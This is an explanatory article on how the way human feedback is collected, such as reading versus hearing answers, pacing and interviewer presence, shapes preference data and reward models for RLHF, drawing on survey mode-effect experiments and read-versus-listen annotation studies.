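# How the medium of feedback collection shapes human preference data for training models

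## What preference data is and where the medium enters

Preference data record which language model outputs people judged better, or how highly people rated them. Developers collect them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of training methods that adjust a model that can already follow instructions so that people like its answers more. An annotator is anyone who supplies a judgment, whether a paid worker, a volunteer, or a user of a chat application who clicks a thumbs-up. Language models now supply many such judgments too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, reports that these synthetic preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

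Developers collect every human judgment through some medium. An annotator may read or hear the model's answers, respond by clicking or speaking, and work quickly or slowly. Survey researchers have long known that these conditions affect how people respond, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling data for models is similar enough to answering a survey for the same lessons to apply. Few experiments have tested this on preference data. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because hardly anyone has studied how small changes to the interfaces affect annotators.

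### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which they prefer. The preferred answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the others. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, predicting how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt. In the last step, the language model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators don't see these new answers, so this step relies on the reward model's predictions of how they would rate them.

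Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assigns each output a score r and puts the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many annotators judge one pair and a share s of them prefer A, the best fit is rA − rB = ln(s/(1 − s)), the gap at which the formula returns s.

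Suppose annotators read two answers on a screen and 75% prefer A. The learned gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If similar annotators listen to recordings of the same two answers and 60% prefer A, the gap falls to ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, little more than a third of its original size. If only 45% of the listeners preferred A, the gap would be −0.20, and training would push the language model towards B.

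A drop from 75% to 60% could mean that annotators chose more carelessly, or that they weighed the answers differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an extension of the formula that multiplies the scores by a "rationality coefficient" β. At β = 0 annotators choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the output with the higher score. If the true gap stays at 1.10 and β falls from 1 to 0.37, the formula gives 60%. It can also give 60% if β stays the same and annotators come to like A less. One pair isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, but a few hundred might be, because a lower β shrinks every gap in the same proportion and keeps the ranking the same, whereas a change in what annotators value will shrink some gaps, widen others and reverse a few. Estimating β is hard in practice, because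 the method described in the survey needs a task whose true scores the researchers already know.

In real collections, most pairs get only one judgment or a handful, so the reward model combines what it learns from similar pairs. This partly cancels out careless errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a medium makes annotators slightly favor long answers, that bias affects every pair whose answers differ in length, and the reward model learns to treat length as a mark of quality. Collecting more data in the same way only reinforces this association.

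### Five choices inside one "mode"

Survey researchers use "mode" to mean all the ways a question is asked and answered. Understanding Society's *Mode Effects* (2019), a briefing from a large British household study, lists six dimensions of mode, including the channel of communication, the degree of privacy and who controls the interview. Another list of six, reproduced in The Survey Statistician (2023), includes speed and pace. Both lists are designed for surveys that use interviewers and questionnaires. For preference data, splitting the mode into five choices that a designer makes is more practical, and a well-known dataset illustrates each one.

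That dataset is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It holds 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models. The researchers recruited participants online and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant typed an opening message on a subject of their choice, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a scale that the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each further turn, which the participant also rated. Participants therefore rated only answers to their own messages, which is unusual in paid annotation. Later uses of PRISM are limited by the fact that all its participants worked in English and that its models, as *PRISM-X* (2026) notes, were at the frontier in 2023.

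| Choice | What the designer settles | In PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation medium | Whether annotators read the outputs or hear them | Text on a screen; instructions told the models to stay within 50 words |
| Response medium | Whether annotators click, type or speak | Moving a slider, with typed comments at the end of the conversation |
| Pacing | How fast outputs arrive, whether annotators can go back, whether there is a deadline | Each answer appeared whole, not word by word |
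| Answer format | Choice, ranking or rating; whether ties count; the layout of the screen | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the number |
| Who is present | Observers, the model itself, suggestions from a machine | The participant rated models in the middle of a conversation with them |

Kirk and colleagues made some of these decisions to prevent known biases. They capped the length of answers so that length would not sway the ratings, and hid the numerical score so that one rating would not anchor the next. They also accepted the drawbacks of a 100-point scale. It records how strongly someone prefers an answer, but it takes annotators more effort than a simple choice, and one person's 70 may be another's 85.

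Changing one of the five choices often changes others. Listeners hear answers one at a time, at the speed of the recording, so switching from text to audio changes the pacing as well as the presentation medium. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared people who read PRISM answers with people who heard them converted to speech. To make the pacing more similar, the study presented the answers one after another to both groups. But listeners had to hear each clip to the end before they could replay it, while readers could skim, so a difference between the groups could still come partly from pacing.

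### Different answers or different people

Two sets of preference data collected in different modes can disagree because people use each mode in different situations, even if the mode itself doesn't change their judgments. Suppose a company adds spoken feedback to its assistant and finds that people who speak their feedback prefer shorter answers than people who click. Speaking may have changed their judgment, or the people who speak may mostly be driving or cooking and would have preferred short answers however they gave feedback.

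Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, distinguish mode effects from mode selection. A mode effect is a difference in measurement, meaning that the same people would answer differently in another mode. Mode selection is a difference in who takes part. Comparing modes without separating the two can be badly misleading. When Understanding Society compared web answers with face-to-face answers, just over 18% of the questions showed a significant difference, but the figure fell to just under 3% after the researchers controlled, as far as their data allowed, for who had answered in which mode. The questions were about British households' own lives, so the ratio may be different for judgments of model outputs.

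Random assignment is the best protection against selection bias. Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned 106 recruits to text or audio, 53 to each, so neither group had chosen its medium. Selection can still bias the comparison if more people quit or are disqualified in one group than in the other. In their study, 7 people in the audio group and 5 in the text group were excluded from the analysis for failing an attention check, a difference too small to worry about. Product feedback lacks this protection because users choose their own device and whether to respond.

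### Two ways a medium changes an answer

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to get by, with less thought than the question requires. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) brought the idea into survey research and described two forms. In the milder one, people search their memory incompletely or combine what they find in a biased way. An annotator with two 600-word answers about a tenancy dispute, and thirty more pairs waiting, might do this by reading the opening lines of each and picking the tidier one. In the more severe form, people skip both the searching and the combining, as when an annotator clicks the left-hand answer every time.

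Social desirability bias occurs when respondents shift their answers towards what they think others approve of. *Determinants of Social Desirability Bias in Sensitive Surveys* (Krumpal, 2011), a review of work on taboo subjects, describes how respondents underreport disapproved conduct and overreport approved conduct. The same bias could affect annotation. An annotator who finds a sarcastic answer funnier and more useful than a courteous one might still mark the courteous one, knowing that a supervisor will look through the choices.

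In surveys, fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Tomova and colleagues point out that an interviewer in the room keeps people attentive but makes them less willing to admit things. People who fill in a form alone are franker but more inclined to rush. Designers of preference data who add or remove an observer probably face the same trade-off, though the evidence comes from questionnaires.

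### Measuring agreement

Annotators often disagree even when the medium stays the same. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agreement of about 73% between the annotators of an early instruction-following model, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The group was small, but the result suggests that when an annotator judges the same pairs in two media, perhaps a third of the choices would flip even if the medium had no effect.

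Percentages like these are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how many options annotators had and how far apart the outputs were. For ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is more informative. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rated rather than from raters or noise. For people who read PRISM answers, Broukhim and colleagues found an ICC of 0.24 for a single rating, so about a quarter of the variation came from the answers. Averaging ratings raises the ICC because individual quirks cancel out. If a single rating has an ICC of r, the mean of k ratings has an ICC of k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r). With about nine readers for each answer, the ICC rose to 0.74.

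Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and it works for both categories and numbers. Its value depends heavily on how researchers code the judgments. The readers in the same study had an alpha of 0.23 on their ratings but only 0.03 on their choices of "A", "B" or "tie". The letters referred to presentation order, which the researchers varied between annotators, so two people who preferred the same answer could record different letters.

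High agreement on either measure does not prove quality, because a layout that led every annotator to favour the answer with more bullet points would raise both.

### No true preference to check against

Researchers can check some survey answers against outside evidence, for example by comparing reported doctor visits with medical records to see which survey mode was more accurate. Even in survey research, such checks are seldom available. Tomova and colleagues describe validation studies, in which some participants answer in both modes, as rare, and *Assessing the effect of data collection mode on measurement* lists deciding which mode measures better among the method's open challenges.

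Preference data can't be checked against an independent record, as a reported illness can be checked against a medical record. If 75% of readers and 60% of listeners prefer answer A, the readers may have been swayed by its neat headings, or the listeners may have lost track of its argument. Both groups may also be right about which answer they would want in their own medium. There may not even be a fixed preference that one medium captures and the other distorts. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people often form their preferences while answering, so the method of asking helps shape them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that every annotation reflects a preference at all.

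Preference data is poorly served by the survey researcher's rule of thumb for sensitive questions, which is to trust the mode in which people admit more. An annotator might enjoy a flattering answer in private but mark it down when a colleague is watching. Both judgments are sincere, so the developer has to decide which one the model should learn from.

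## What survey experiments found when the medium changed

Survey researchers have compared home visits, telephone calls and self-completed questionnaires for more than half a century. When an interview is done by telephone instead of in person, the interviewer is out of sight, the conversation tends to move faster, and the respondent can't look at a printed list of answers. Most annotators work alone at a screen, so whether a survey result applies to them depends on which of these differences produced it.

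### How the medium acts on a respondent

An interviewer can get people to try harder. Hope, Campanelli and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects*, describe how interviewers explain confusing tasks, ask respondents to turn off the television, and make them feel they might have to justify an answer. Over the telephone, interviewers can still explain and encourage, but they can't see when a respondent is doing something else, such as cooking dinner.

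An interviewer also reduces privacy, which could make people more or less guarded. Holbrook, Green and Krosnick (2003), in *Telephone versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples with Long Questionnaires*, reasoned that people might be more frank on the telephone because they can't see the interviewer frown. But callers can't show identification, and they have less chance to build trust than an interviewer who spends an hour in someone's home.

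Web respondents set their own pace, but silence feels awkward on the telephone, so the interviewer and respondent may both hurry. Holbrook and colleagues suspected that telephone respondents also match the interviewer's talking speed.

Survey researchers expect people who read a list of answers to favour early options (a primacy effect), because they may stop at the first acceptable one. They expect people who hear the list to favour late options (a recency effect), because listeners are more likely to remember the last one. According to a review, *The impact of administration mode on response effects in survey measurement*, the mode of administration also changes how earlier questions affect later answers, but it has little influence on the effects of question wording.

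Several of these conditions matter because they change how much thought people give to a question. In his 1991 paper on satisficing, the psychologist Jon Krosnick held that its likelihood rises with

task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

Nobody measures the three quantities in common units, so the formula can't produce a number. Still, halving someone's motivation doubles the ratio, and the increase is twice as large for a person with half the ability. A survey mode that lowers motivation should therefore harm answers most among people who already find the questions hard.

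Satisficing leaves signs in the data. Respondents who give up may choose "don't know" whenever the questionnaire offers it, or pick a reasonable-looking point on a scale and repeat it for every item. Those who only reduce their effort may choose the first acceptable option. They may also agree with any statement, because reasons to agree come to mind more easily than reasons to disagree. Any of these answers can be honest, so researchers compare how often they occur in similar groups that answer in different modes.

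### Telephone or face to face

Holbrook and colleagues looked for these signs in three American experiments, from 1976, 1982 and 2000. In each, interviewers asked two national samples the same questions, one by telephone and the other at home. In 2000, they telephoned 801 people and visited 1,006. The interviews were long, averaging over an hour in 2000. Because telephone samples tend to miss poorer and less educated people, the researchers adjusted the results for education, income, age and other characteristics.

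| Face to face → telephone | 1976 | 1982 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No opinion" answers | 62% → 69% | 17% → 24% | 11% → 19% |
| Repeated ratings (index from 0 to 1) | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.41 | – |
| "Agree" or "yes" answers | 33% → 37% | – | 31% → 33% |
| Socially desirable answers | 76% → 81% | 41% → 46% | 41% → 44% |

The questions changed between years, so only the differences within each year are meaningful. The high "no opinion" figures for 1976, for instance, come from a single question that began by inviting people to say if they had no opinion.

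All the signs of satisficing were more common on the telephone. Most differences were a few percentage points, but some groups showed much larger ones. In 1982 interviews conducted by the same organisation, the share of "no opinion" answers among people who had not finished high school was 32% face to face and 53% by telephone. Among better educated people it was 14% face to face and 19% by telephone. Few of the individual comparisons between education groups were statistically significant, but when Holbrook and colleagues pooled all three experiments, the effect of the telephone was reliably stronger among the less educated, as Krosnick's theory predicts.

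The telephone interviews in 2000 were also about six minutes shorter, yet 9% of telephone respondents complained about the length, compared with 1% of those interviewed in person at home. This fits the idea that telephone respondents were less engaged, but it doesn't show whether the cause was hurry, distraction or the lack of face-to-face contact.

Telephone respondents also gave more socially desirable answers, despite their distance from the interviewer. Interviewers recorded more suspicion from them, and Holbrook and colleagues concluded that the trust built during a visit probably outweighed the privacy of a call, though they could not test this explanation directly. They also compared separately drawn samples, so people who agreed to a telephone interview may have differed from those who agreed to a visit in ways that the adjustments missed.

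In *Causes of Mode Effects*, Roberts and Jäckle (2012) analysed an experiment that could separate some of these causes. It was run in Budapest in 2005 as part of the research programme of the European Social Survey, a study of attitudes across Europe. The researchers drew households from a single list and randomly allocated them to three groups. Interviewers questioned 685 people by telephone, 518 in person without visual aids, and 515 in person with showcards, printed cards listing the possible answers. Comparing the telephone group with the in-person group without cards isolates the effect of the interviewer's physical presence, and comparing the two in-person groups isolates the effect of seeing the options.

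Telephone respondents again gave more socially desirable answers. Across 23 questions, they chose the desirable answer 3.5 percentage points more often than people visited without cards. The cards made no detectable difference, which suggests that the interviewer's presence caused the gap. The difference between the telephone and a normal visit with cards was about as large as the difference between men and women on the same questions.

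Roberts and Jäckle found no extra satisficing on the telephone. Telephone respondents were no more likely to agree with statements or repeat the same rating than people interviewed in person without showcards. They chose the last option 3.6 percentage points less often, although both groups only heard the options. The effect of mode was not consistently stronger among older or less educated people.

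The Budapest results may conflict with the American ones because the interviews differed in length. The Budapest interviews took about 25 minutes and covered varied topics, whereas the American questionnaires were much longer and, in the election studies, mostly about politics. Tiredness might bring out differences between modes that don't appear in a short, varied interview. But neither team experimentally varied the length, and the populations also differed. The American finding on "no opinion" answers had no real counterpart in Budapest, where interviewers accepted a "don't know" but did not offer it. The evidence that people present themselves more favourably on the telephone than in person is therefore stronger than the evidence that they put less thought into their answers.

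The null result for showcards also applies only to how people received the answer options, because interviewers read the questions aloud in both visited groups. Roberts and Jäckle did not check whether interviewers used the cards as intended. Their experiment provides little evidence about annotators who have to hear two long answers instead of reading them.

### Taking the interviewer away

Most annotation platforms have no interviewer, so comparisons with web surveys are more relevant. In 2009, Hope and colleagues randomly allocated adult British internet users to a face-to-face interview, a telephone interview or a web questionnaire. They kept the wording as similar as possible across the modes and analysed responses from 945 people.

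The web group did worse on hard tasks. One question asked people to rank six places, from their street to Europe, by how important each was in their everyday life. On the web, 49% gave the same rank to at least two places, compared with 18% of those interviewed in person. On a second ranking task, about improving the neighbourhood, the figures were 29% and 16%. The web questionnaire had no error messages. Software that rejects repeated ranks would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't make anyone think harder about the ranking, so the same lack of effort might become harder to see.

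Web respondents also chose the middle of the scale more often on some questions. When asked whether they would do a lot of research before an important financial decision, 13% of web respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 4% of those interviewed face to face and 5% of those interviewed by telephone. Telephone respondents, however, agreed more often than web respondents on the two questions where the difference was significant. This suggests that people may agree partly out of politeness towards the interviewer, and not only to save effort. Hope and colleagues found almost no clear primacy or recency effects, so favouring the first or last option is a less dependable sign of satisficing than the theory implies.

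On sensitive questions, people mostly gave more socially desirable answers to an interviewer than on the web. The share who agreed that people with serious mental health problems had as much right as anyone else to live in their neighbourhood was 65% face to face, 69% by telephone and 44% on the web. The share who agreed they would worry about housing near their home for people with such problems was 38% face to face, 36% by telephone and 53% on the web. A habit of agreeing can't explain both results, because the tolerant answer was "agree" to the first statement and "disagree" to the second.

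In *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys*, Berzelak and Vehovar compared 89 questions across the same three modes in a pilot survey about families and relationships. They also found that web respondents were less prone to giving socially desirable answers, and judged this to be a major source of the differences between modes.

Removing the interviewer seems to make people franker but less careful, at least when the task is hard. Distance alone doesn't have the same effect, since people interviewed by telephone were no franker than those interviewed in person at home. An annotation team therefore can't assume that moving a supervisor from the room to a call will make annotators as frank as they would be working alone.

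### Checking answers against university records

If fewer people admit something embarrassing in one survey mode than in another, some may be hiding it, or different kinds of people may have responded in each. Researchers need to know the true answers to tell which.

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, checked survey answers against university records. They asked recent University of Maryland graduates about flattering parts of their academic record, such as honours, and embarrassing ones, such as failing grades. Interviewers recruited everyone by telephone, and after a few screening questions the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes. Some continued with a human interviewer, some switched to an automated voice system on the same call, and the rest received a link to a web questionnaire and an offer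 of $20.

The web questionnaire led graduates to report more sensitive information, and to do so more accurately, than the human interviewer did. The automated voice came in between. This ordering suggests that removing the human helps, but that an automated voice still isn't equivalent to a screen. The comparison can't show why, because a recorded voice differs from a web page in pace as well as channel, and the web group received a payment that may have affected who finished.

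Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau also found that sensitivity depended on both the person and the mode. A question about failing grades is presumably harmless to someone who never got one and awkward for someone who did, so a single list of "sensitive questions" for everyone will miss part of the problem.

A companion analysis by Olson and Kennedy (2006), *Examination of the Relationship between Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, shows how much the records add. They combined the three modes and compared the graduates' answers with two sets of true figures, one for everyone in the sample and one for those who answered the question.

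| | Records, whole sample | Records, those who answered | What those people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a D or F grade | 62.1% | 60.7% | 45.5% |
| Graduated with honours | 9.8% | 12.3% | 17.2% |
| Had donated to the university | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| Graduated in 2000–2002 | 24.8% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

Those who answered the question about grades had almost the same record as the whole sample, so nearly all of the error came from misreporting. People reported their donations almost correctly, but donors were much more likely to take part. Better privacy might reduce misreporting of grades, but it would not bring in the missing non-donors. Without the records, the researchers would have seen only the last column and could not have distinguished misreporting from uneven participation.

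Checks of this kind are rare because researchers need a question with a factual answer, an independent record of that answer, and permission to link the two. To show who is missing, the record must also cover people who declined to take part. Even then, it may contain errors or cover only a few of the questions. In the Maryland study, researchers could check seven questions, and the participants were graduates of one university who had agreed to talk about it, so the sizes of the errors may not hold elsewhere. The study is useful because it showed that the extra admissions on the web were more accurate, which researchers could only assume in the experiments on attitudes.

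### The usual size of a mode effect

The experiments above concentrate on questions where researchers expected the medium to affect answers. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026) covers a broader range, combining 4,113 estimates of mode effects from 90 experimental studies published between 1967 and 2024. Most effects were below 0.2 standard deviations. Larger ones were more common when only one mode involved an interviewer, when people heard the questions in one mode and saw them in the other, and when the subject was sensitive.

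The effects of having an interviewer and of hearing questions rather than reading them may partly overlap, because moving a survey from the telephone to the web changes both at once. The review also found that many studies reported too little about who dropped out and how uncertain their estimates were. Any effects depended on the question, the modes and the population, so researchers have no standard correction to apply everywhere.

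On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points. The 21-point gap that Hope and colleagues found between face-to-face and web answers about neighbours with mental health problems is therefore about 0.4 standard deviations.

An effect that survey researchers call small could matter for preference data when two outputs are close. If 55% of annotators prefer answer A in one mode, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 10 points, leaves 45% in the other, and the reward model learns to score B higher. If 90% prefer A, the same shift is only about 6 points and A stays far ahead. A small average effect is therefore less reassuring for close pairs, where developers most need human judgment.

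Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, found small mode effects on sensitive questions when they compared the web with interviews in person or by video. But a survey that started on the web and then used in-person interviews gave much the same associations between variables as a web-only survey would have. This gives some reason for optimism because a reward model also learns associations, such as how preferences vary with length or tone. In such a survey, however, interviewers visit only the people who haven't answered on the web, so the second mode affects just part of the data. Preference data collected entirely in another mode could differ more.

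### From respondents to annotators

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that labeling data is much like answering a survey. Both require people to understand a question, form a judgment and fit it to the available answers. Labelers may therefore take the same shortcuts as survey respondents, and survey researchers have decades of experience in spotting those shortcuts.

Their paper argues for using this experience and for joint research, but it doesn't test whether a mode effect from a survey reappears at the same size in a preference task. The similarity is a good reason to look for the same kinds of error in annotation, but annotators work under different conditions, which should make some errors rarer and others more common.

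Disclosure should matter less in annotation than in surveys. An annotator who says that one explanation of photosynthesis is clearer than another reveals very little about themselves, unlike a graduate who admits to a failing grade, and there is usually no interviewer to impress. The finding that people present themselves more favourably by telephone than face to face therefore has little direct bearing on ordinary annotation.

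Some judgments still reveal something about the annotator. Preferring one answer on immigration to another, for instance, may reveal a political view. The Maryland graduates differed in which questions they found sensitive, and similarly a pair of outputs may be harmless for most annotators but awkward for the few whose preference goes against the guidelines. If those few hide their view, the data will show more agreement than exists. Nobody has established how often this happens in preference annotation, and the survey evidence can only suggest which subjects to watch.

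Satisficing is likely to be the greater problem. Many platforms pay by the task, which rewards speed. At 50 cents per comparison, annotators who spend two minutes on each earn $15 an hour, and those who spend thirty seconds earn $60. A survey respondent who hurries gains only free time. Annotators may also judge hundreds of pairs in the same format, which is more like the long American questionnaires than the short, varied interview in Budapest.

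Annotation can also be harder than answering a survey. A typical survey question is a sentence or two about the respondent's own life or opinions, while an annotator may have to compare two long answers about tax law and notice that one cites the wrong threshold. In Krosnick's terms, the task is difficult, ability is low for anyone who doesn't know tax law, and motivation falls if careful work pays no better than quick work. Since ability and motivation multiply, the theory predicts the worst shortcuts when non-experts judge specialised outputs late in a long session. That prediction needs testing on annotators, because even in surveys the link with education appeared in the American data but not in Budapest.

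Some features of paid work, however, may make annotators more careful than survey respondents. Annotators practise, so the hundredth comparison may take less effort than the first. A platform can check their work and stop sending tasks to careless people, while most survey researchers have no similar control over respondents. Pay can also keep people attentive if it depends on quality, or if it is hourly, as it was for participants in PRISM.

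The survey signs of satisficing have counterparts in preference tasks. An annotator who has stopped comparing outputs might call every pair a tie, give every output about 70 on a slider, or keep choosing the one on the left. If the form asks whether an output is helpful, they might answer yes every time, much as a survey respondent might agree with every statement. Earlier items may also influence later judgments, as earlier questions do in surveys. But annotators can also judge by something visible at a glance, such as length or neat formatting, and the usual survey measures don't catch this shortcut. Someone who always picks the longer answer will look attentive by those measures because they will vary between left and right and rarely declare a tie.

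Survey researchers who find that 5% more people chose "no opinion" can report the figure and allow for it. A reward model learns from thoughtless choices as well as careful ones, so a form of satisficing that is minor in a survey could have a larger effect on a trained model, even at the same rate.

Developers can use only part of the Maryland method for annotation. They can plant a factual error in one of two otherwise identical answers and see whether annotators in each mode notice it, much as the Maryland study used university records to identify incorrect reports about grades. This tests whether annotators read or listened carefully, but it can't establish whether they should prefer a warm answer to a brisk one.

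## Choose whether annotators read or listen

Developers of voice assistants often use preference data from people who read the answers, and assume that the preferences still hold when the text is converted to synthetic speech. The survey experiments don't show whether this assumption is safe, because respondents heard only short questions. Research on audio preferences is also scarce. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed roughly 500 papers, only 30 of which applied preference learning to audio.

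### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using answers from PRISM. They took 100 exchanges, each with two answers to the same message, and converted the answers to speech in one neutral female voice. A quarter of the pairs came from the 10% of conversations whose answers differed most in length. After exclusions, 48 readers and 46 listeners judged 20 pairs each, so every answer received about nine ratings in each medium. Both groups read the earlier turns on screen. They rated each answer on PRISM's 100-point slider and then chose A, B or a tie.

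Listening took 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for reading. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, one judgment on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about $2,600 from readers and $4,500 from listeners. The listeners didn't find the task harder, though, and they agreed with each other about as well as the readers did. The ICC for the average of about nine ratings was 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers.

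Readers and listeners both rated the second answer slightly higher, by about 2.6 points. Survey researchers would expect this recency effect only in listeners, but the readers may have shown it because they also received the answers one after the other. Being able to go back to the first answer didn't remove the effect, although listeners replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials. Random ordering keeps the effect from favouring any particular answer on average, but the effect still adds noise to each judgment.

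Listeners also gave higher ratings overall. Broukhim and colleagues compared both groups with PRISM's original participants, who had rated answers to their own messages. On average, the outside readers came within half a point of the original ratings, while the listeners rated the same answers 7.3 points higher. The readers may still have disagreed with the original participants about which answers deserved high ratings, because two groups can have the same average and rate individual answers differently. If a developer pools ratings from both media, an answer that listeners scored at 78 could seem better than one that readers scored at 72, even if either group on its own would have rated the two equally.

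### When a rating gap counts as a preference

Developers sometimes turn ratings into choices with a cut-off, counting any pair whose ratings differ by less than a set number of points as a tie. When annotators declared a preference, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners, so a cut-off that suits readers can wrongly count many of the listeners' preferences as ties.

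Suppose a developer chooses a 30-point cut-off after looking at text data and applies it to 1,000 preferences that listeners declared. Most of them become ties, because about 500 have gaps of 20 points or less and others have gaps between 20 and 30. A listener who scored two answers at 80 and 60, and said the first was better, is recorded as undecided. The same cut-off turns fewer than half of 1,000 readers' preferences into ties. A reward model trained on both sets would learn that spoken answers differ less in quality than written ones, purely because of the cut-off.

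Listeners might have had smaller gaps only because they used less of the scale. To check this, Broukhim and colleagues divided each gap by the spread of that person's ratings. On a subset of 30 prompts, the adjusted gap was still about a fifth smaller for listeners. It isn't clear whether listeners perceived smaller differences or were more willing to choose based on a small one.

The researchers recommend setting a separate cut-off for each medium or training on the ratings themselves. If the form also asks for a choice, as theirs did, the developer can use that choice directly. The average gap for ties was between 3 and 4 points in both media, so a cut-off close to those values would also do less damage than one of 30.

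### Whether readers and listeners pick different winners

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings in each medium and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. The same answer won among readers and listeners on 53 of the 100 prompts. The researchers describe this agreement as near chance, since random picks would match on about 50.

That comparison makes the effect of the medium look larger than the evidence supports. Two groups of readers would also disagree about some winners, and people change some of their own choices when they judge a pair again. The fair benchmark is therefore the agreement between two groups who use the same medium.

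An appendix to the paper gives this benchmark for 30 prompts from a follow-up experiment. The researchers repeatedly split each medium's raters into two random halves and compared the winners. The two halves agreed on 54% of prompts for readers and 56% for listeners. These figures are uncertain because there were so few prompts, with a range of about 43% to 70%. Even so, raters using the same medium agreed barely more often than readers and listeners agreed with each other.

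The halves contained only four or five people per answer, whereas the main comparison set about nine readers against about nine listeners. Larger groups should agree more often, and a rough calculation shows by how much. If the rating gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two groups whose average gaps have a correlation of ρ pick the same winner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 55% implies a correlation of about 0.16. Doubling the number of raters raises it to 2 × 0.16/(1 + 0.16), or 0.28, by the same formula that gives the ICC of an average. The expected agreement between two full groups of readers is then about 59%. With 100 prompts, the observed 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly below 59%.

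One weakness of the benchmark is that its 30 prompts were unusually hard to agree on. All of them had earlier turns of conversation, and the readers' ICC for averaged ratings was only 0.45 on them, compared with 0.74 on the full set. Two groups of readers might agree on well over 59% of all 100 prompts, in which case the 53% figure would look more like evidence of a real effect of the medium. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could repeat the split on the full set.

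Winners can be this unstable even with an ICC of 0.74 or 0.81 because the ICC covers all 200 answers, and raters can agree that one prompt got better answers than another without agreeing on which answer in each pair is better. For example, one prompt might have two good answers, with true scores of 84 and 82, and another two poor ones, with true scores of 45 and 43. Almost everyone will rate the first pair above the second, which raises the ICC, but they may split evenly over the winner of each pair. Reward models learn from the differences within pairs, so their training signal can be very noisy even when the ICC for single answers is high.

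A different analysis in the same paper provides better evidence that the medium matters. The researchers modelled the gap between each person's two ratings, rather than counting winners, and let the effect of the medium vary by prompt. This model fitted the data significantly better than one with a single effect for all prompts. The estimated effects had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so changing the medium would move the gap by more than 13 points in either direction on about a third of prompts. The average shift was close to zero because the change favoured one answer on some prompts and the other answer on others.

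This model estimates how much individuals differ and accounts for it, which the count of winners does not. Reading and listening therefore probably lead to different preferences on some prompts, but the experiment can't show how often the winner actually changes.

Reversals may be more common in follow-up messages. Forty of the prompts made sense only with the previous turn, and on these the winner differed between media 68% of the time, compared with 35% for prompts that stood alone. Noise alone should not push disagreement above 50%, so some of these reversals are probably real. However, the researchers tried several ways of grouping the prompts, and 40 is a small sample. The type of prompt, such as a factual question or a request for advice, did not significantly predict the size of the effect.

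### What listeners can't skip

Ratings rose with answer length in both media, by 4.9 points per standard deviation of length among readers and 3.5 among listeners. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Longer answers may have been better, but both groups judged the same words, so quality can't explain why ratings rose more among readers. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that readers can see at a glance how much an answer contains, whereas listeners can't skim.

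Annotators' written reasons fit this explanation. Readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often. When a prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three elaborate facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the longer answer by 82 to 48, and listeners preferred the shorter one by 91 to 58. On another prompt, an answer that recommended something light to watch ran on into an invented dialogue. Readers barely marked it down, since they could ignore the extra text, but listeners had to hear it all and rated the answer 34, against 75 for the alternative. These were among the three largest reversals in the study, so typical differences were much smaller.

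Two years earlier, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had also found that listeners tolerated long answers less than readers did. They took 80 requests that someone might make to a voice assistant, generated answers with GPT-4 and asked three annotators to score each answer in each medium. Every annotator did both reading and listening tasks, in random order.

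| Average score, out of 2 | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
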